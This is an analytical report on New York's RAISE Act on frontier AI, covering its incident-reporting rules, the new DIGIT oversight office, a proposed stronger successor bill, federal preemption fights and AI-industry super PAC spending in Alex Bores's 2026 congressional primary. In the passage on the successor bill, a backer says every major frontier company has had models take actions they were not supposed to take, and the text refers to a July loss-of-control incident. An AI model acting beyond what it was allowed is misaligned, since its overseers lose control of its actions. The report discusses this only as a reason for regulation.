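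The sponsors of the FRONTIER Act, a federal bill, seem to have noticed the problem. The bill's July text (*The FRONTIER Act*, Rep. Lori Trahan's office, 2026) uses nearly the same four kinds of incident but drops the requirement of death or injury for stolen weights and loss of control. The July incident would very likely have qualified under that text.

### How the state is preparing

Hochul announced a plan early in 2026 for an Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT) to oversee the state's AI and digital technology laws (National Law Review, *New York Governor Unveils New AI Agenda*, 2026). DIGIT, an office in the Department of Financial Services, will administer the RAISE Act.

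Spangler (2026) reported in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* that the office got its first full-time employee only in September. Hochul also said then that the state could require safeguards such as a "kill switch", which the RAISE Act's sponsors had left out from the beginning. She would probably need a new law for that, because the rulemaking power mostly covers reports and publications.

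DIGIT opened its registration portal on November 10, and large developers have until January 1 to register. Also on November 10, Hochul launched a $55 million AI safety research center at Binghamton University, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). Slashdot's *New York Launches Nation's First State AI Testing Program* (2026) says the center will test AI systems independently. That could give the state some technical knowledge of its own, but the RAISE Act doesn't require any company to provide a model for testing.

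A week later, Attorney General Letitia James announced a unit to enforce AI law, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). DIGIT does not appear to have published draft regulations yet. The law doesn't require any, and a new office could reasonably read some incident reports before deciding what else to ask for. For now, companies have to decide for themselves what it means to describe something "in detail".

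The law also lets DIGIT share reports with other governments. In *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, Narayan (2026) suggests using an existing platform for financial regulators as a secure channel. Other states could then learn of an incident without building their own reporting systems.

### RAISE Act 2.0

At the end of October, before the first law had taken effect, Gounardes and Assemblymember Jordan Wright introduced a much stronger bill, S10731, which they call the RAISE Act 2.0. It would cover frontier model developers that have spent more than $1 billion on development over three years, whatever their revenue. That would include well-funded companies with nothing to sell yet, which Hochul's revenue test exempts.

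StateScoop describes these main provisions:

- **Examiners:** independent experts with a state license would evaluate each company's safety practices and risk assessments.
- **Automated research:** companies would report every quarter how much of their AI research AI does, and whether it speeds up work on future models. They would have 72 hours to report a significant increase in a model's risk or in its ability to automate research.
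- **Computing power:** DIGIT could limit the computation a company uses for training and automated research when this is necessary to reduce catastrophic risk.
- **Court orders:** the attorney general could ask a court to halt dangerous activity, which could include restricting a model's deployment in New York.

Snyder argues for the bill on the grounds that the industry's race is outpacing the science of making models safe. He says every major frontier company has had models take actions they weren't supposed to take. He also argues that the state needs examiners who understand the technology as well as the companies' own researchers do, so that companies can't run "circles around them". Print A of the 2025 bill included a version of this, a yearly outside audit. *Require Outside AI Audits* reproduces a separate bill that the same two sponsors introduced this year.

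The power to restrict computation is the easiest part to attack. The Reason Foundation's complaint that officials would make the legislature's choices applies more strongly here than it did to the 2025 bill. An agency that hired its first full-time employee in September would decide when to restrict a company's main input, under the loose standard of what is necessary to reduce catastrophic risk.

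Geography is another difficulty, because most frontier training happens outside New York. A state can set conditions for selling a model to its residents, but limiting how much computation a company uses in a Texas data center invites a constitutional challenge. Even if the limit held up in court, it would bind only companies that do business in New York. Competitors elsewhere, including Chinese labs, could keep training. A company facing a serious limit might also give up New York customers for a while.

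Independent examiners would be hard to find, because few people can evaluate a frontier model, and many of them work for the companies, used to, or would like to. Strict rules on independence would leave the state with very few examiners, while lax ones would bring back the problem of companies judging their own work. Opponents can also argue that New York should first see what it learns from the existing reports, though this is less persuasive because the definition of an incident is too narrow to include the one in July.

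Outside examination and reports on automated research fill gaps, and a state can run both. Limits on computation belong with a national government, if anywhere. The bill is unlikely to become law soon. New York bills lapse when the two-year legislature ends in December, so the sponsors will have to reintroduce it in January. The governor, who insisted a year ago on matching California, would also have to sign it.

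### The fight over preemption

President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws on December 11, 2025, eight days before Hochul signed the RAISE Act. In it, he told the attorney general to set up a task force whose only job is to challenge such laws in court. He also threatened to withhold part of the federal broadband grants of states with "onerous" AI laws. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine thought the New York and California laws could be "prime targets".

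The order doesn't cancel any state law. A president can direct federal lawyers to sue, but preemption needs a basis in the Constitution, an act of Congress or a valid federal regulation. Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center, has made this argument, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). In July the Federal Trade Commission sought comment on a proposed statement that federal law implicitly overrides a law like Colorado's where the two conflict. Butler's group replied that the commission has no such power.

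No lawsuit against the RAISE Act appears to have followed, though one may come once the law is in force. The federal government can get results without winning in court, as it did in Colorado. The Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI both sued over the state's 2024 AI law, and in May, before any court had ruled, Colorado replaced it with a weaker one based on giving people notice. New York is safer because its law requires so little beyond California's, which has applied since January.

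Congress could override New York's law, and in the summer it looked as if it might. A draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan would have preempted state laws for three years, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported in June. Their FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, which followed in July, would bar states from placing new substantive obligations on AI developers in risk transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting. Those areas cover most of the RAISE Act and much of its proposed successor, although one could argue from the word "new" that laws already passed would survive.

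Trahan has since changed course. Her revised version of November 19 calls for "floor preemption", which would let a state law stand if it protects people more than the federal one. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, describe three serious bills before Congress in early December, and none would override stronger state laws. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and give the government power to block dangerous models:

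- **FRONTIER Act:** Trahan's bill relies on independent organizations to verify companies' work and sets no binding federal safety standards. Obernolte has not formally joined the new version.
- **MONITOR Act:** Senator Adam Schiff's bill would require approval before a company releases an advanced model.
- **SAFE AI Act:** this draft, the only one with a Republican sponsor, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. It would also let the federal testing office limit how fast a company's models improve or what goes into developing them. Most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months.

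Any of these would go further than New York's law. The administration, which set out to stop state regulation, also goes further in some respects. Hashim and colleagues write that the MONITOR Act would in effect formalize the administration's current approach to releases, and that a White House body called the SI Force has given frontier developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors. The RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, does not require audits.

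Floor preemption would create disputes over which law protects people more. New York might keep its 72-hour deadline while a broader federal definition of an incident replaced its narrow one. The RAISE Act partly prepares for this by letting DIGIT accept compliance with a federal reporting rule in place of New York's, if the federal rule is equivalent or stricter and the state gets a copy of each report.

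Democrats take control of the House in January, which makes Congress less likely to pass a law that voids New York's outright. To enact a federal law of their own, Democrats would still need President Trump's signature or enough votes to override a veto.

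## The 2026 congressional primary and the AI industry's money

Bores entered the race for New York's 12th congressional district in October 2025, two months before the governor signed the RAISE Act. Representative Jerry Nadler was retiring from the seat. The district covers Manhattan from 14th Street to the top of Central Park, and is so Democratic that winning the party's primary in effect wins the seat.

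Eight candidates were on the ballot. *How a New York Primary Wound Up at the Center* (Nichols, 2026) describes what the main ones offered. Micah Lasher, an Assembly member from the Upper West Side who had worked for both Nadler and former mayor Michael Bloomberg, offered to continue Nadler's detailed committee work. George Conway, a former Republican lawyer, promised to hold President Trump to account. Nina Schwalbe, a health researcher, wanted to gradually lower the Medicare eligibility age. Jack Schlossberg had family ties to the Kennedys. Only Bores made AI his main issue.

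### Why Leading the Future chose him

Leading the Future launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million from Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and the investor Ron Conway, according to *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026). NOTUS's *Jerry Nadler’s Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary* also lists Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of Palantir, as a funder. The money came from OpenAI's president and investors, though journalists often call it OpenAI's.

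The network copied Fairshake, a super PAC the cryptocurrency industry used in the 2024 elections. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) describes the method as raising a huge sum, spending it against candidates who want to regulate the industry, and helping friendly candidates in both parties.

The network's stated mission is to oppose policies that "stifle innovation" or help China lead in AI, along with "those who support that agenda", as Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026) reports. The network believed Bores had just written such a policy. In November 2025 it announced that it would target him, and an early ad argued that laws like the RAISE Act would create a "chaotic patchwork of state rules that would crush innovation".

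Bores's campaign had a different explanation. Alyssa Cass, a strategist who worked with it, told Janssen that the network wanted to show every member of Congress that regulating AI leads to "complete political destruction" (*The AI Industry Is Spending an Insane Amount*, 2026). A spokesperson for Leading the Future replied that "any claim that we oppose regulation is flat wrong".

The network's support for a national framework doesn't explain why it spent so much on one seat. Molly White, an independent researcher, told Michigan Public that a junior member of Congress would have little influence on AI law in the next couple of years. She thought both sides were mainly sending a message to other candidates.

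### The ads and his work at Palantir

The early ad was about AI, but other ads attacked Bores's work at Palantir and tied him to deportations by one of the company's customers, Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE). That attack was odd for this network, since one of its donors had helped found Palantir. Bores's supporters also complained of ads accusing him of secretly working for the AI industry.

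The tactic made sense because Manhattan Democrats care far more about deportations than about whether AI laws are consistent from state to state. The industry's groups also tailored their messages to voters elsewhere. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) analyzed more than 300 online video campaigns. Think Big, the Leading the Future affiliate that also attacked Bores, praised a Utah Democrat for having "fought back against MAGA", while another of the ads called a Texas Republican a "MAGA warrior".

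His opponents also disputed his claim that he left Palantir because it renewed its ICE contract. Even by his own account, he worked there while it held the earlier contract, though that doesn't mean he worked on it himself. If he did give up a good job in protest, the episode counts in his favor, but voters had only his word for his motive.

### The money on his side

By February 19, 2026, Leading the Future had spent $1.1 million against Bores. The Democratic arm of a rival network then put in its first $450,000 for him, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic-Backed Group Jumps Into New York Congressional Race* (2026). Leading the Future later told Janssen that "Anthropic and its allies" had started the spending war, but in this race Leading the Future spent first.

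Adam Kovacevich, who runs the tech trade group Chamber of Progress, has a better version of the argument. In *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026), he says investors created Leading the Future in response to Anthropic's support for state AI laws. That may be true, but Anthropic was supporting bills, and Leading the Future was the first of the two networks to spend on elections.

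The rival network, Public First, worked in this race through Jobs and Democracy PAC, a super PAC linked to the nonprofit Public First Action. Anthropic gave the nonprofit $20 million in February, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave the network $1 million. Sledge reports that Anthropic has barred the nonprofit from spending the company's money on elections. Under that restriction, Anthropic's gift could not pay for the ads directly, but a large gift for other work can free up other donors' money for campaigning.

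Two more groups helped Bores:

- **You Can Push Back:** the cryptocurrency billionaire Chris Larsen started this super PAC, which had spent nearly $2 million on the race by the day before the vote.
- **Guardrails Alliance:** teachers' and professors' unions, the Working Families Party, other progressive groups and some tech workers fund this one. It had raised $5 million but began with only $250,000 of ads, in the last week of the campaign, according to Wimbish (2026), in *Tech Industry Defector in NY-12 Gets Boost From New Super PAC*.

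One of the Guardrails Alliance ads accused "AI oligarchs" of spending millions to buy the seat. By then, groups with ties to the AI industry were spending more to support Bores than to oppose him. The two sides had different policy aims, but a voter who didn't want tech companies choosing members of Congress had reason to be annoyed with both.

### What the published totals count

The best figures come from Federal Election Commission filings, in which super PACs must report what they spend for or against a candidate. By Hashim and Irwin's count, Leading the Future spent $8.2 million against Bores. Sledge calculated that the Leading the Future and Public First networks spent $21.3 million together, which leaves about $13.1 million for Public First. NOTUS reported roughly the same on election night.

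Other totals differ mostly because they include more groups. City & State's *Micah takes Manhattan* uses a Politico tally that adds Larsen's super PAC. *'Give the American people a say in how AI develops'* (Gioino, 2026) gives a total for all outside money in the race.

| Total | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Over $7.6 million | Leading the Future against Bores, probably an earlier count | Gioino |
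| $8.2 million | Leading the Future against Bores | Hashim and Irwin |
| $21.3 million | Leading the Future and Public First, for and against Bores | Sledge |
| About $26 million | $8 million against Bores and $18 million for him, including Larsen's group | City & State |
| About $27 million | $8 million against Bores and $19 million from all AI safety groups for him | Rogelberg |
| Over $40 million | All outside money, including money for Lasher | Gioino |

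On the night he lost, Bores said his opponents had spent "over $10 million", nearly $2 million more than the total for Leading the Future in the filings. He gave no breakdown. Leading the Future put spending on his side at $21 million "across 5 dark-money super PACs", also more than journalists found.

### Did AI money beat him?

With 98 percent of scanners reporting, Lasher had 39 percent of the vote and Bores 35. Schlossberg had 11, Schwalbe 7 and Conway 6. City & State named OpenAI among the night's winners, and NOTUS called the result one of Leading the Future's first victories in a competitive election.

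Lasher would have lost his lead if two voters in every hundred had switched from him to Bores, and the $8.2 million spent attacking Bores might have swayed that many. The attacks also began months before anyone spent much to defend him.

But Bores had more than twice as much AI money behind him as against him. The only other big spender was a super PAC backed by Bloomberg, which spent $10 million to help Lasher. Together with Leading the Future's $8 million, that made the two sides almost even, at about $18 million each. Bloomberg's money had no obvious connection to AI, and it may have helped Lasher more than the attacks on Bores did.

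Lasher also had advantages that didn't depend on super PAC money. Nadler, Governor Hochul and many of the local Democratic clubs endorsed him. Only registered Democrats could vote in the primary, and they are the voters such endorsements reach. Lasher came from the West Side, Nadler's political base, and Bores came from the East Side. City & State presented the result as the West Side keeping its seat. Such local loyalty could easily produce a four-point gap, though it would take results by neighborhood to prove it.

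The course of the race doesn't suggest that the attacks made Bores lose, either. By mid-June he was one of two front-runners, according to Nichols, who linked to an Emerson College poll. In Michigan Public's view, the many ads and mailers had mainly raised his profile in a crowded field. Rogelberg writes that Lasher was still the favorite, so the attacks aren't needed to explain his narrow win.

The vote was not a verdict on AI regulation, because a voter who cared about the issue could choose either Bores or Lasher. Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act, which Bores wrote, and after winning he promised to pursue the same AI agenda as Bores. In his victory speech he told the two big AI companies that he "won't be taking my cues from either of you", and he later endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of the industry. Even if the $8.2 million that Leading the Future spent against Bores caused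 his defeat, the nomination went to another supporter of the act.

On this evidence, AI money probably didn't decide the race. The attacks may have lost Bores votes, but they also drew money to his side that probably won some back, and nobody can separate the two effects in a single election.

### Did the attacks backfire?

In an essay for The Nation a week before the vote, Bores (2026) welcomed Leading the Future's spending and called it "a credential". He held to this view after losing, saying in a statement that his opponents "set out to make people afraid to stand up to them" but had learned how ready people were to push back (quoted in Moore, 2026, *New York primary could forecast future for Democrats*).

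The attacks on Bores did draw money to his side. Moore writes that they prompted the groups linked to Anthropic and Larsen to spend millions on him. A second-term state assemblymember could hardly have expected that kind of help, or so much national press, if the industry had ignored him.

The attacks may not have won him votes. He already represented part of the district and might have come second without them. Moore considers it unclear whether the attention helped or hurt his chances of winning. A candidate who has just lost also has a reason to say that the other side's plan failed.

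The later backlash was clearer. Brockman withdrew a $25 million donation to Leading the Future after OpenAI's staff objected, and Conway regretted ever giving to it, according to an aide. Hashim and Irwin reported this in Transformer, which isn't a neutral observer because its own coverage had helped provoke the staff revolt. But the network's filings support the general picture, since they show no new donations in the third quarter of 2026. The Bores campaign was only one of several reasons for donors to have second thoughts, and public anger about AI had grown for other reasons too.

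### Did the spending deter other politicians?

Kovacevich told Rogelberg that a politician who pushes AI regulation without the industry's input becomes a target. If this threat worked, other candidates should have gone quiet on the issue.

In February 2026, three months after Leading the Future singled out Bores, Axios' *Democrats run on AI policy in 2026 campaigns* (2026) found that a growing number of Democrats were making AI regulation central to their campaigns. In October, Abdul El-Sayed, the party's Senate nominee in Michigan, called for a ban on superintelligent AI, a far stricter measure than anything in the RAISE Act.

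Deterrence is hard to see, though, because a candidate who decides not to mention AI rarely says why. In September, Common Dreams' *'F*ck the Consultants'* (2026) highlighted a complaint that candidates were avoiding the subject "for fear of unleashing attack ads". The accusation comes from people who want Democrats to be bolder, and it includes no example of a race that AI money changed. But it fits with other reporting. After the midterms, Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, predicted that members of Congress would be less afraid of the industry's groups, which assumes they had been afraid.

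By autumn, politicians who wanted to regulate AI had less reason to fear the industry's money. The two networks had put $50.7 million into the primaries, but Sledge found that only 5 percent of their direct spending went to contested races in the general election. Leading the Future, the larger of the two, mostly supported candidates in safe seats. It wants politicians to fear regulating AI, but it weakened that threat by spending $200,000 to help Representative Nathaniel Moran, a co-sponsor of the AI Kill Switch Act.

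Its record in November was poor. It lost the only competitive race it entered, in South Carolina, where a related super PAC that promotes data centers had spent $400,000 on Darline Graham. Wins in safe seats are weak evidence of influence, because those candidates would probably have won anyway.

One loss doesn't prove that AI money is useless. Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins, and many well-funded campaigns failed that night. The safety groups' good results don't prove that their support helped, either, since they had backed many Democrats in a very good year for the party.

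Voters' priorities also limit what either side can claim. *Was this the AI election?* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) cites a New York Times/Siena poll in which fewer than 0.5 percent of respondents named AI or data centers as their most important issue. Large majorities want more regulation, but a politician who ignores them on AI may lose few votes over it. A well-funded threat should be most effective in that situation, since politicians can easily see the risk of annoying the industry and would gain little by standing up to it.

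Leading the Future still had over $20 million in October, and Hashim expects it to regroup for 2028. The industry has far more available. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) counted over $180 million that AI companies and their leaders gave to political groups before the midterms, though this includes Anthropic's donations to the other side. The spending against Bores doesn't seem to have stopped Democrats from campaigning on AI regulation, but it may have kept some cautious candidates quiet, and it could do so again if public attention fades.

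### Who Decides

Bores started a nonprofit called Who Decides on September 15, 2026, with his former chief of staff, Anna Myers. It had raised $10 million by its launch and hopes to raise $20 million more in 2027, before the next presidential election.

He told Gioino that most voters already know what they think about an issue like Medicare, but that with AI even the questions are still "up for grabs". The group wants to bring together organizations that Democrats already trust and help them write their own AI agendas, with a "shared floor" of policies they all support. Bores had built a similar coalition of 55 organizations for the RAISE Act. Who Decides will work through local groups in 11 battleground states because it can't match Leading the Future's budget.

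The plan addresses a weakness in Bores's campaign, which had plenty of advertising while Lasher had the clubs and the endorsements. Local organizations take years to build, and $30 million could help a great deal if it pays for organizers instead of television.

The first poll from Bores's group shows how hard its job will be. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reports that voters in both parties wanted the American public, not billionaires in Silicon Valley, to decide the future of AI. That wording makes the result almost inevitable, since few people will say they prefer billionaires. The more useful finding is that the 1,502 registered voters ranked AI last of 13 issues. This finding is easier to believe because the group published it even though it weakens the group's own case.

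Blue Rose Research, a Democratic polling firm, had found by June that no issue had gained more in importance to voters than AI, although it still ranked only 29th of 39. Industry groups argue that people don't dislike AI enough to change their votes, and that safety groups take credit for victories they didn't cause. The low ranking supports the industry groups' view for now, but it can also support the case for Bores, who wants to shape opinion before it settles.

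Who Decides should expect fair questions about who funds it. Many donors to Bores's campaign worked in the AI industry, and nonprofits generally don't have to name their donors publicly. The group would be wise to publish its donor list.

Bores told Gioino at the launch that seven major presidential candidates had contacted him since the primary. Another 16 members of Congress had done so within about a week, after an Anthropic employee's public resignation drew attention to AI safety in Washington. All of them were Democrats, though he said he would talk to anyone. A nonprofit that helps one party prepare its message may find it harder to win Republican votes for a national law, even though Republican voters also favor regulation.

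Who Decides also has competition from Tomorrow Together, a separate Democratic group that spent $6.5 million in the midterms on candidates who want more AI regulation. In November, Tomorrow Together began a $1.1 million research project on how to talk to voters about AI before 2028, according to ABC News' *Democratic political group launches new push to shape AI agenda* (2026). Bores set out to do something similar in September, and the two groups will presumably ask many of the same donors for money.
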